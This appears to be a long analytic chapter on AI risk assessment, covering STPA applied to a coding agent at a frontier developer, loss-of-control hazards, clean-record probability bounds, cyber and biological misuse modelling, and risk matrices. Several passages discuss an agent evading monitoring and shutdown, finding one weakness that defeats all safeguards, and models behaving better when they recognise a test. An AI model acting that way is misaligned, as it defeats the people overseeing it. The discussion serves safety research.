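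Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes those methods did and many more, at lower cost. This claim deserves some caution because Leveson helped invent the method and the handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for the comparisons. Koessler and Schuett attribute the claim that STPA finds more causes to its inventors, and they recommend STPA less strongly than the simpler bow tie. Even if STPA does find more causes, they are not necessarily the important ones.

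### A coding agent inside its developer

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to an AI agent that writes code inside an imaginary frontier developer. Such an agent may be able to change the company's software and infrastructure, and perhaps the systems that train and test AI models. The researchers based the company on public documents, mainly developers' safety frameworks, risk reports and the law, and gave it reasonable safeguards, including monitoring, human review and limits on what agents can do. They then looked for ways people could still lose control.

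The control structure has three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer, and the agent, which controls the code but is itself controlled by the people.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | People lose control over the company's internal infrastructure or code |
| Hazard | Safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy |
| Constraint | Safeguards must match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times |
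| Unsafe command | The safety team shuts down the agent too late, after it has produced harmful output |
| Loss scenario | The team sees that it must act, but the company's decision procedure delays the shutdown |

Suppose the company replaces its coding model overnight with a much more capable one. Its monitoring and permissions were adequate for the old model, but with the new one the company is already in the hazardous state, even though nothing has broken and nobody has made an obvious mistake. Every person and device may still be following the rules the next day, when the new model does something harmful faster than the old one could have and the safety team needs an hour to get approval for a shutdown that should take a minute.

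The researchers also derived constraints for a company that has already entered this state. The company must detect the mismatch, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to work that the existing ones can cover. If losses have occurred, it must halt the model, audit everything the model did, and repair the damage. Before the model resumes, the company must also check the safeguards against the abilities the model has shown.

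The researchers examined seven commands and identified 22 ways they could be unsafe. A language model then generated about 250 loss scenarios, which the researchers checked, and a second copy of the model grouped them into 35 general types. Many of these types have little to do with broken equipment. In some, people trust the agent because it has done well before, or assume that someone else is watching it. In others, a real warning gets lost among routine messages.

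The second method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), checks a written plan for missing responsibilities and missing feedback. The researchers applied it to the safety frameworks, risk reports and other material that developers had published by spring 2026, together with the applicable laws. They found about 50 gaps or questions. The documents were fairly detailed about monitoring and access controls but vague about who was in charge. They gave nobody clear responsibility for assessing catastrophic risk, reporting incidents, or pausing a model. Several automated safeguards enforced rules that no named person kept up to date. One named officer could approve wider use of a model before a full audit, but the documents named no counterpart who could narrow its use.

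These gaps are in the public record, and a company may well have assigned the duties internally. The gaps still matter because California's law requires developers to assess catastrophic risk and submit summaries, and outsiders cannot hold anyone to a duty when the documents do not show who has it.

With the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), analysts look for ways that ordinary variations in people's work could combine to cause a disaster even when every control works as intended. The study describes four such ways. Pressure to work faster may loosen several safeguards at once. A new model may arrive before the company has adjusted its controls. People may gradually come to use the agent's own code as the standard for reviewing and testing its later code. Finally, reviewers may read the agent's explanation of a change first, and end up checking whether the code matches the explanation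 instead of judging the code independently.

All of this is plausible, but Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that any of it happens in a real company. FRAM is meant for observing people at work, but they had only documents. The method also assumes that people and systems are trying to do their jobs, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately evades its controls. They discarded two other patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality problems. They did not rank the remaining hazards because the necessary data are not public.

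They also say that other analysts with the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards, and they describe their results as "one defensible application of each method". Such variation is normal for these methods, which at least let others inspect the analysts' judgements, but it is a bigger problem for catastrophes than for common accidents. If an analyst overlooks a common hazard, an accident will probably reveal it within a few years, and the next analyst can add it, but a hazard that leads to one enormous loss may give no warning beforehand.

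### Paths that nobody has named

Hazard analysis is therefore open to the objection that analysts can examine only the scenarios someone has thought of. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a version of this objection after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that some systems are so complex, and their parts so tightly connected, that they will have accidents nobody can foresee or prevent. Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed for safety broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be extremely serious.

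Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, consider this too pessimistic. They agree that it is usually impossible to predict every accident in a complex system, but argue that safety does not require it. A shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing every way a ship might sink. Engineers can also simplify a system or loosen the connections between its parts. ASK Magazine's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) similarly lists preventing foreseeable accidents and minimising the effects of unforeseen ones among the aims of system safety.

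Analysts can cover many causes at once by identifying a condition that the system must never enter. A list of component failures is open-ended, and each entry covers only itself. At the Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, the crucial constraint was that the chemical methyl isocyanate must never touch water. An analyst who listed a leaking valve, a badly isolated pipe and a saboteur with a hose could still miss a fourth route for the water, which the constraint would also cover.

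A constraint protects people only if it is enforced. Water did reach the chemical in 1984, and the escaping gas killed thousands of people. The constraint covers unknown routes only if engineers enforce it in a way that doesn't depend on the route. Storing none of the chemical at a plant prevents every leak of it, while fitting a better valve prevents only leaks through that valve. Never giving an AI agent access to a critical system is like storing none of the chemical, and filtering its commands to that system is more like fitting the valve.

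Someone still has to name the forbidden state. The chemists at Bhopal knew how water would react with methyl isocyanate, but a frontier model may acquire a dangerous ability that no previous model has had and that nobody has thought to forbid. A broader constraint, such as "the model must never contribute to a catastrophe", covers every path but gives an engineer nothing to build or test. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to use the word "unsafe" when describing a hazard for much the same reason.

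The company must also be able to tell when it has entered the forbidden state. Carlucci and colleagues' constraint refers to the model's actual capabilities, but a developer knows these only through tests. Ziosi and colleagues warn that tests may understate them, for example because the model has less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools during testing than it will have later. The developer could then violate the constraint for months while its records show compliance. Designing safeguards for capabilities well above the tested level would help, although nobody knows how large the margin should be.

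If people lose control of an AI system, its shutdown mechanism may no longer work, so it is a less reliable safeguard than a lifeboat, which a sinking ship does not interfere with. Carlucci and colleagues partly address this by treating any dependency that prevents a safe shutdown as a hazard in its own right, and by requiring other means of stopping the system, such as isolating it from the network. Hospital capacity and vaccines are more like lifeboats, because they save lives in a pandemic however it started.

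In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) are cautious about how far STPA extends. They agree that a system can cause a loss while every component works as intended, and they provide prompts to help analysts find the causes. But their work so far concerns a simple system with one controller, and does not fully cover groups of AI agents, AI systems that modify their own training, or situations in which nobody is in control from the start. They leave open whether the approach would work for an AI system with general, human-level intelligence.

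The lack of a controller matters most for slow damage to a society. When courts, newsrooms and ministries all depend on the same few models, no single person gives the commands, so an analyst has trouble drawing even the first diagram. Stating forbidden conditions improves on listing failures because it can protect people against unforeseen causes of a foreseen danger, but it offers little protection against a danger that nobody has recognised or that nobody can control.

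### Where the system ends

Analysts first have to decide what belongs to the system. Leveson and Thomas advise them to include the parts that the designers can at least partly control. In their example of a nuclear power plant, the engineers cannot control the wind and may have no say over where the nearest city is, so both are outside the system. The engineers can control the release of radioactive material, so that is the hazard. The deaths it could cause still count as losses, even though the victims live outside the plant.

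A developer could treat biological misuse in the same way. It cannot control whether a terrorist group exists or has a laboratory, so it would assume both as part of the worst-case environment. The analysis would start from deaths outside the company but cover only what the company can control, such as whether its model gives dangerous help to people the company has no reason to trust.

Carlucci and colleagues also draw the boundary at the developer, but they take the losses from the point of view of the company and its executives. There are six:

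- intellectual property or confidential information;
- the integrity of the company's ethical standards or safety policies;
- reputation;
- revenue or shareholder value;
- compliance with the law;
- human control over internal infrastructure or code.

None of them involves a death, which the researchers acknowledge "appears to understate the stakes". They class deaths and the loss of human control over critical infrastructure as losses to society, which they treat as a separate stakeholder at a higher level. They argue that mixing the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse to produce useful requirements.

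That concern is reasonable, but the nuclear example suggests that an analysis can draw a narrow system boundary and still count society's losses. The study chose both where the system ends and whose losses count, and the second choice did more to remove deaths from the list of losses. The resulting list looks much like the top of a corporate risk register, so in effect the study adopted the enterprise framing at the first step of its hazard analysis.

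The later steps do not correct this, because analysts trace every hazard back to a loss on the original list and can use those losses to set priorities. If the agent introduces a flaw into software that hospitals use, the flaw matters under the six losses above because it threatens the company's reputation and legal position. It would probably be a top priority if the list included deaths. Many of the safeguards would be the same either way, and a company that keeps control of its own agents makes outsiders safer too. But when protecting the public costs more than the company would lose, the analysis gives the company a reason to pay for that protection only if deaths are on the list.

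STPA allows a longer list of losses, which Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues say can include human extinction, economic collapse and authoritarian control. Analysts could also draw the boundary around a whole society. The developer would then be one of the things that legislators and regulators control, using incident reports as feedback. The system would also include hospitals and power companies, and their ability to limit the damage. The drawback is that no single organisation could act on all the results.

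The supply chain between the company and society is hard to assign to either. Other firms adapt frontier models and build them into their own products, which blurs the difference between producer and user. Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on drawing boundaries in such cases and no standard way to list who depends on whom. For example, a developer might test a model without laboratory software, while a customer who has such software assumes the developer has tested the model. Each could carefully analyze the hazards of its own system without examining the combination of model and software that could start an outbreak.

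## Estimating the probability of an event that has not happened

Hazard analysis can give a developer a list of paths to disaster, but not the probability of each one. For ordinary harms, the developer can usually start from its own records. If two of its last forty releases leaked customer data, it has a rough rate. It has no past cases to count for a pandemic that began with a model's advice, or for a lasting loss of control, so it has only the absence of such events so far, some test results and expert judgement.

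### What a clean record can show

A clean record limits how high a probability could plausibly be. Suppose a developer runs n independent trials, each with the same unknown probability p of disaster. The probability that every trial is clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long clean run would take a lot of luck, so statisticians look for the value of p at which the run would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

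(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3 per cent on the probability of disaster, with 95 per cent confidence, after 1,000 trials without a disaster. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about 3 million such trials.

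The bound is an upper limit on the probability, not an estimate of it. After 1,000 trials without the event, the true probability could be 0.2 per cent or zero, and the record gives little help in choosing between them. With only a few trials, the bound is nearly useless. If each of the four years since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 counts as one trial without a catastrophe, the 95 per cent bound on the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe is 53 per cent. This figure comes from the full equation because the shortcut is too rough for so few trials. The four years are therefore consistent with both a negligible risk and a risk of 20 per cent a year.

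Counting conversations instead of years gives billions of trials, but the rule of three assumes that trials are independent, and these are not. Copies of a model share the same weights, so they tend to fail in the same situations. If a developer runs 3,000 test prompts 1,000 times each and sees no failures, it has 3 million results but has sampled only 3,000 situations. It can therefore put an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the share of situations that lead to failure, rather than the one in a million that 3 million independent trials would support.

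The probability doesn't stay the same either. Developers replace their models every few months, customers connect them to new tools, and a model may recognise a test and behave better in it than it does in use. Attackers also search for prompts that work instead of choosing them at random, so a failure that random testing would find once in 10 million tries could still be the first thing a skilled attacker uses.

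Some trials appear free of failures only because nobody has found the failures yet. For example, a coding agent may have left an undiscovered flaw in a hospital's software last year. Human extinction could never appear in any record, because nobody would be left to keep one.

Even a valid upper bound on the failure rate may not be very reassuring if a system is widely used. At one failure per million requests, a service that handles 100 million requests a day would fail 100 times a day.

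### Small risks over many years

Small yearly risks also add up. If the probability of disaster is p each year and the years are independent, the probability of at least one disaster in t years is 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ. At 1 per cent a year, the probability of at least one disaster in 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent.

| Yearly probability | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
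| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

A company that wanted to keep the 50-year risk below 1 per cent would have to keep the yearly risk below about 1 in 5,000, which it could not confirm from its own history.

The table assumes that the yearly risk is constant and known. If the risk started at 0.1 per cent and doubled every year, the cumulative risk would pass 12 per cent within seven years. Uncertainty about the yearly risk can lower the cumulative risk. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 2 per cent or zero. The average risk in the first year is still 1 per cent, but the 50-year risk is 32 per cent instead of 40, because in half the cases the disaster never happens.

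### Building a probability from its parts

Engineers often estimate the probability of an event that has never happened from the rates of smaller failures that could combine to cause it. A particular reactor may never have melted down, but pumps, valves and operators fail often enough for analysts to measure their failure rates and combine them into a probability of core damage. This method, called probabilistic risk assessment, came to prominence in the Apollo space programme and later spread to nuclear power and chemical plants.

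*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to general-purpose models, which have no separate parts with known failure rates. An assessor works through a taxonomy of the system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect. For each entry, the assessor writes scenarios that trace the steps from the system to a harm, then estimates each scenario's severity and likelihood.

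The severity scale has six bands, each with equivalents in money, lost jobs, environmental damage and social disorder, so it can also cover society-wide harm that causes no deaths.

| Severity band | Deaths | Example of comparable size |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more | A bad multi-car crash |
| Tragic | 20 or more | A plane crash |
| Severe | 700 or more | The attacks of 11 September 2001 |
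| Devastating | 40,000 or more | The Iraq War |
| Extreme | 3.5 million or more | A pandemic worse than Covid-19 |
| Globally catastrophic | 500 million or more | A pandemic of Ebola with a long incubation period |

Unlike California's definition, this scale separates small disasters from enormous ones.

The likelihood bands are each ten times wide, from "between 1 in 10 and certain" down to "between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million", with one more for things that are practically impossible. To choose a band, the assessor breaks the scenario into steps and estimates each on the condition that the earlier ones have happened. In the simplest version:

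P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Multiplying the invented values 1 in 2, 1 in 50 and 1 in 20 gives 1 in 2,000, which falls in the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A fixed table then converts the severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9.

Assessors estimate the probability of each step from whatever evidence is available. If testers got past a safety filter in 30 per cent of attempts, that result is partial evidence for one step. For steps that have not been tested, assessors use comparisons with past events and their own judgement, and they must write down their assumptions. Team members make separate estimates, compare their reasoning where the estimates differ widely, and record the highest estimate that they still find plausible after the discussion.

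Wisakanto and colleagues chose wide probability bands because exact figures for unprecedented events would imply false precision. They acknowledge that people are bad at telling one low probability from another, that another team might not reproduce the results, and that assessors with the wrong incentives could badly distort them. They argue that a documented estimate to the nearest factor of ten is still a better basis for decisions than calling a catastrophe "plausible". That seems right for choosing which scenarios to work on, but it is less clear that such an estimate could show a model to be safe.

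The method's report card can also understate tail risk, because it gives the highest risk level among the scenarios in each group instead of adding their risks together. This stops minor scenarios from diluting a serious one. But if there are ten separate routes to a pandemic, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, their combined probability is almost 1 in 100, and the card would still show the level of a single route. Another table does count the scenarios at each level.

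### Modelling cyber misuse

Cybercrime is a good place to test this kind of modelling because attacks happen every day. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of it for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. The work had six steps:

1. They chose nine combinations of attacker, target and method, from amateurs who send phishing emails to leading states that spy on governments.
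2. They split the yearly loss in each scenario into four factors, described below.
3. They estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, using threat intelligence, law-enforcement data, past cases and expert review.
4. They chose two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, to represent an AI system's ability.
5. They asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
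6. They combined the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for every factor from the range the experts gave, and records the spread of totals.

The four factors multiply:

Yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Small increases in several factors can multiply into a large increase in losses. Suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $500,000. The yearly loss is $50 million. If AI raises these figures to 120 groups, 25 attempts, 7 per cent and $600,000, the yearly loss rises to $126 million, although no single factor has grown by more than 40 per cent.

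The probability of success is itself a product of the probabilities of several stages, because an attacker has to get in, run malicious code, gain privileges and so on. Murray and colleagues took these stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue with 14 categories of attackers' tactics.

The estimates of AI's effect came mostly from judgement. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Those nine assessed one scenario, ransomware against small companies, in two rounds with a discussion in between. That scenario alone required up to 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible values.

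In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected loss above the level without AI, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. The expected loss fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The language model's answers suggested that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but part of the fall was an artefact of the model's ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. These ranges left out the expensive outcomes and so lowered the average.

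The scenario that both human experts and a language model estimated shows how uncertain the totals are. The language model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. Because the estimates are multiplied together, the increase in total risk calculated from the human experts' figures could be more than ten times the increase calculated from the language model's. The human experts also disagreed among themselves, and they disagreed more about quantities when the imagined AI system could solve harder tasks.

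Estimates varied widely even for a single step in an earlier pilot. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely a criminal group was to create working malware. The starting figure without AI was 25 per cent. Estimates rose to 30–35 per cent with the models of the time, and to 40–65 per cent with a model that could solve the hardest tasks in the study. The researchers excluded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question.

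The nine cyber models are more useful for finding disagreements than for setting policy, and the researchers who built them advise against using the exact figures in decisions. A developer can also learn little from them about catastrophes, because the researchers favoured scenarios that had often happened before and counted all harm in dollars, even in attacks on infrastructure that could kill people. For an entirely new kind of attack, the baseline number of attempts is zero, and multiplying it by any increase still gives zero. The method then needs an absolute estimate, which no record can provide.

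### What uplift studies can supply

An uplift study replaces one of these judgements with a measurement. Researchers give the same task to two groups, one with an AI system and one without, and measure the uplift as the difference in how many people succeed.

For biological misuse, the result would fit into a chain like the one for cybercrime. Suppose ten people a year tried to start an epidemic, 2 per cent of them could do the laboratory work without AI, and those who could had a 1 per cent chance of completing everything else. The expected number of epidemics would be 0.002 a year, or one every 500 years. If an uplift study found that AI raised success in the laboratory from 2 to 12 per cent, the expected number would rise to about one every 83 years. But the study would have measured only the laboratory step. If one person or a hundred tried each year instead of ten, the expected number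 would be ten times lower or higher.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), the companion to the cyber study, describes work by Righetti and Halstead that follows this logic. They ask how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would become if AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of science undergraduates to make pathogens as complex as influenza.

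Uplift studies are expensive and measure only models that already exist. Nobody can run a realistic one on a state intelligence agency, and real attackers may be more skilled, more patient or better funded than the volunteers. Small studies also cannot rule out low success rates. By the rule of three, if none of 50 volunteers with AI completes the task, the true success rate could still be as high as 6 per cent.

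There is little official guidance on how to run these studies, but NIST has begun to write some. On 24 November 2026 it asked for comments on the initial public draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the US administration's name for AI. The comment period runs until 22 February 2027.

### The dispute over loss of control

Carlucci and colleagues considered quantitative modelling for their study of a coding agent but rejected it because they think it fails at every stage for loss of control. They point out that there is no catalogue of the steps involved and that there have been no past catastrophes. They also consider tests of propensity, which measure a model's tendency to do something dangerous rather than its ability to do it, too immature to supply reliable numbers.

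The opposing arguments mostly predate the study, so they do not reply to it directly. The SaferAI methodology lists loss of control among the risks it should eventually cover, with adaptations, though it excludes diffuse harms such as labour market disruption. It argues that mapping the steps is useful even before anyone adds numbers, and that adding them lets people see exactly where they disagree. Unlike the phrase "significant risk", which can mean anything, a prediction that losses will rise tenfold can turn out to be wrong.

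Another defence is that decision-makers can't avoid estimating. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on when they warned against the launch. Anyone who chooses to do nothing is also relying on some view of the odds. On this argument, a company that releases a model without estimating the risk of losing control of it has still treated that risk as low enough to accept.

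The lack of past catastrophes is the weakest of the three objections, since analysts use probabilistic assessment when the final event is rare. The missing catalogue and the immature tests matter more. For example, a coding agent could cause a disaster only if it tried to evade its controls, the monitoring missed the attempt, and the shutdown then failed. The developer can measure how often its monitoring misses staged attempts. But if experts' estimates of the chance that the agent would ever try range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000, the estimated probability of disaster also varies ten-thousandfold, however well the developer has measured the monitoring.

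Multiplying the probabilities of the steps may also be wrong, because the steps may not be independent. Suppose three safeguards each miss 1 attempt in 100. If they fail independently, all three will miss the same attempt 1 time in a million. But an agent that understands the safeguards may look for a weakness that defeats all of them together. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding one, the probability of getting past all three is about 1 in 1,000, which is 1,000 times higher than the estimate that assumes independence.

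A developer could reasonably use such a model to compare designs or find the estimate that most needs better evidence, but shouldn't use the total as proof that loss of control is unlikely. The two groups may disagree less than their papers suggest, since Jakub Kryś of SaferAI is an author of both the cyber models and the 2026 study.

### When the reasoning itself may be wrong

The example of the three safeguards is a case of a more general problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe has really calculated it on the condition that the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the event that the argument is sound, the probability people need is:

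P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and thinks that even then the catastrophe would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The terms are:

- if the argument is sound: 1 in a billion × 0.999, or about 1 in a billion;
- if it is flawed: 1 in 1,000 × 1 in 1,000, or 1 in a million.

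The total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong. If the report had calculated one in ten billion instead, the total would barely change.

The chance that an argument is flawed is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They distinguish errors in the background theory, in the model that applies it to the case, and in the calculation. Even calculation, the simplest of the three, goes wrong surprisingly often. Studies in hospitals suggest that about 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations involve a dosing error, even though lives are at stake, and NASA lost a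 Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

When an estimate is as low as one in a billion, doubt about the argument behind it raises the estimate, because the true probability can be at most one in a billion lower but could be much higher. For a moderate probability, an error could just as easily have made the estimate too high as too low, so the correction hardly matters.

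Ord and colleagues point out that a second, independent argument can lower the estimated risk, even though any single argument might be flawed. If the second argument also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the total risk in the example falls to roughly two in a billion. This calculation requires the arguments to be independent. Two safety reports on the same model are not independent if both rely on the same capability tests, because one mistake in the tests would undermine both.

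Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared could destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. It uses the same reasoning to question how much such figures can mean, since no human argument is that reliable.

The correction is likely to be larger for AI, because AI theory is much less settled than particle physics and a flawed safety argument could leave a substantial risk. If an argument that a model is safe has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious flaw, and such a flaw would leave a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe, the risk is at least 1 in 10,000, whatever figure appears in the report. Those inputs are also guesses, but a developer that reports a much smaller risk should be able to explain why its reasoning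 is more reliable than in this example.

### Fat tails

So far each catastrophe has had one probability and one size. In practice a developer has to consider a range of sizes, and the total then depends on how quickly larger losses become rarer. In a thin-tailed distribution, larger values become rare very fast. Adult height is an example, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average. In a fat-tailed distribution, very large values remain too probable to ignore.

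Suppose events with ten times as many deaths are ten times rarer. Then events that kill between 1 million and 10 million people add as much to the expected number of deaths as those that kill between 100 and 1,000. If they are only five times rarer, the amount added doubles with each tenfold increase in deaths, so the larger range adds sixteen times as much as the smaller. Decades of records might contain only events from the smaller range.

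In work on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 that an expected value can even be infinite. He started with a bell curve of possible outcomes whose width is not known exactly. Allowing for every width that limited data cannot rule out produces a distribution with a fat tail. The expected value becomes infinite when this tail is combined with a standard economic assumption that money matters more to people as they become poorer, without any upper limit.

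In one common version of that assumption, each halving of what people have to live on makes an extra dollar four times as valuable. Between the tenth halving and the twentieth, the dollar's value increases about a millionfold. With a fat tail, the probability might fall by a factor of only about eight over the same range. Value keeps growing faster than probability shrinks, so the sum never settles at a finite number. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it means society should give up almost everything today to have slightly more in the worst future.

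William Nordhaus, another economist who studied climate change, gave the main reply, which was that the infinite expected loss depends on assuming both that the tail stays fat all the way to total ruin and that the value of a dollar rises without limit as ruin approaches. People don't behave as if this were true, since they accept a small risk of death for a modest benefit when they drive to a shop. With any upper limit on how bad an outcome can be, the expected loss is finite and analysts can compare costs and benefits as usual. Weitzman agreed that a limit was needed, but pointed out that the result then depends heavily on where the analyst sets the limit, and that the data don't determine where it should be.

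Nordhaus is right about the infinity. An AI catastrophe can't kill more people than there are, so the expected number of deaths among people alive today is finite. But Weitzman's practical point still holds, because that number may depend mostly on the worst outcomes, which we know least about. *Big Bang, Low Bar* discusses the related worry that a big enough imagined disaster could justify banning almost anything, however improbable the disaster. It answers that the probabilities people have proposed for AI disasters are far from tiny. This describes the debate fairly but doesn't show that those probabilities are correct.

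The choice of framing also affects the tail of the distribution. A company's own losses are capped, so the figures in an enterprise assessment stay finite and fairly stable. In a harm-based assessment, the tail extends to harm affecting the whole population, and the figures are far less certain because they include more of the harms that matter.

Modelling choices can also exclude extreme losses. Murray and colleagues note that damage per attack probably has a fat tail, which experts find hard to account for when estimating an average. Their simulation also gives every quantity a fixed maximum, so it can't produce a loss above a certain size. They suggest modelling extreme losses separately, and reporting the probability that harm will exceed a given amount alongside or instead of the expected loss. Unlike an expected loss, the probability that an event will kill more than a million people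 can't be infinite, and it doesn't depend on whether the worst case is ten million deaths or a billion. That probability is still hard to estimate when no such event has happened.

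## Ranking rare disasters against frequent harms

A developer that has listed its risks and estimated their probabilities still has to decide which to work on first. Most large organisations do this with a risk register, a list that gives each risk a likelihood rating, an impact rating, an owner and a response. NIST recommends risk registers for cybersecurity, partly because the two ratings later help managers set priorities across the enterprise.

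A risk matrix ranks risks on a grid, with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. Each cell has a score or a colour, usually red for the most urgent risks and green for the least. According to Pickering's *Risk Matrices*, safety staff use the grid to describe and rank risks, to justify proposals, and to show that a safeguard has worked by pointing to a lower rating.

### The NIST scale and its Berkeley version

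NIST wrote its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) for the security of federal information systems. The guide's impact scale has five levels.

| Impact | What the event could be expected to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | Have several severe or catastrophic effects | 10 |
| High | Stop an organisation from performing a primary function, cause major financial loss or damage to assets, or cause death or life-threatening injury | 8 |
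| Moderate | Make those functions much less effective, cause significant financial loss or damage, or injure people significantly but not life-threateningly | 5 |
| Low | Have limited effects, such as minor injury or minor financial loss | 2 |
| Very low | Have negligible effects | 0 |

The scale covers harm to the organisation, individuals, other organisations and the nation, so it mixes the enterprise and harm-based framings. A major financial loss and a death both rate high. An event that killed a million people would presumably rate very high, the same as one that killed one person and bankrupted one company.

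The guide's likelihood scale for accidents and errors is even coarser at the rare end. Its lowest level covers everything that happens less than once in ten years, so a flood expected every twenty years and a disaster expected every million years get the same rating. In the guide's matrix, very low likelihood and very high impact combine to give a low risk. A separate table describes the effects of a low risk as "limited", which doesn't fit a disaster that kills a million people. Multiplying the scores instead of using NIST's matrix would be worse, because the lowest score is 0 and any risk with very low likelihood would score zero.

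Assessors may drop an unprecedented risk before it reaches the matrix. They first judge how relevant each event is, from "confirmed", for events the organisation has seen itself, down to "predicted" and "possible". If an event falls below the organisation's cut-off, they can leave the remaining columns blank. An AI catastrophe that has never happened would usually be in one of the two lowest levels. NIST offers all these tables as starting points and expects organisations to adapt them, so a developer that copies them unchanged shares responsibility for the risks it leaves out.

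Barrett and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, adapted the impact scale for AI. They replaced "the Nation" with "the Nation or society as a whole" and added factors to the high level that could lead to catastrophe for society:

- failures that could strike several critical services together;
- other harms that could build up or spread across society, such as the same bias affecting much of the population;
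- many possible high-impact uses or misuses beyond the intended one;
- an ability to speed up the improvement of AI itself;
- badly specified goals, as when a social media system promotes extremist content because it keeps people watching.

These factors make it harder for an assessor to rate a model by its effects on the company alone. But most of them describe the system, not the size of the loss, and almost any frontier model has many possible high-impact uses. Every frontier model would then rate at least high. That is a good reason to examine them all closely, but it doesn't help a developer rank two scenarios for the same model. Barrett and colleagues also allow assessors to replace the scale with numerical estimates and set thresholds, which would work better for ranking.

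### Nine injuries and a hundred deaths

Many companies give likelihood and impact a rating from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. Suppose a developer uses these invented scales:

| Rating | Likelihood in a year | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1% | Inconvenience |
| 2 | 1% to 10% | Minor injuries |
| 3 | 10% to 50% | Serious injuries |
| 4 | 50% to 80% | 1 to 99 deaths |
| 5 | Above 80% | 100 deaths or more |

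Risk A is bad medical advice that seriously injures ten people, and Risk B is a pandemic that kills a million. Risks C and D are as improbable as B, but C kills a hundred people and D kills a billion.

| Risk | Yearly probability | Harm | Score | Expected harm in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 serious injuries | 5 × 3 = 15 | 9 injuries |
| B | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million deaths | 1 × 5 = 5 | 100 deaths |
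| C | 1 in 10,000 | 100 deaths | 1 × 5 = 5 | 0.01 deaths |
| D | 1 in 10,000 | 1 billion deaths | 1 × 5 = 5 | 100,000 deaths |

The matrix ranks A far above B, although B's expected harm is a hundred deaths a year and A's is nine injuries. The ratings show only an order, but multiplying them treats a 5 as five times a 1. In fact, A is 9,000 times as likely as B, and B hurts 100,000 times as many people as A. Adding the ratings instead would still put A ahead, by 8 to 6.

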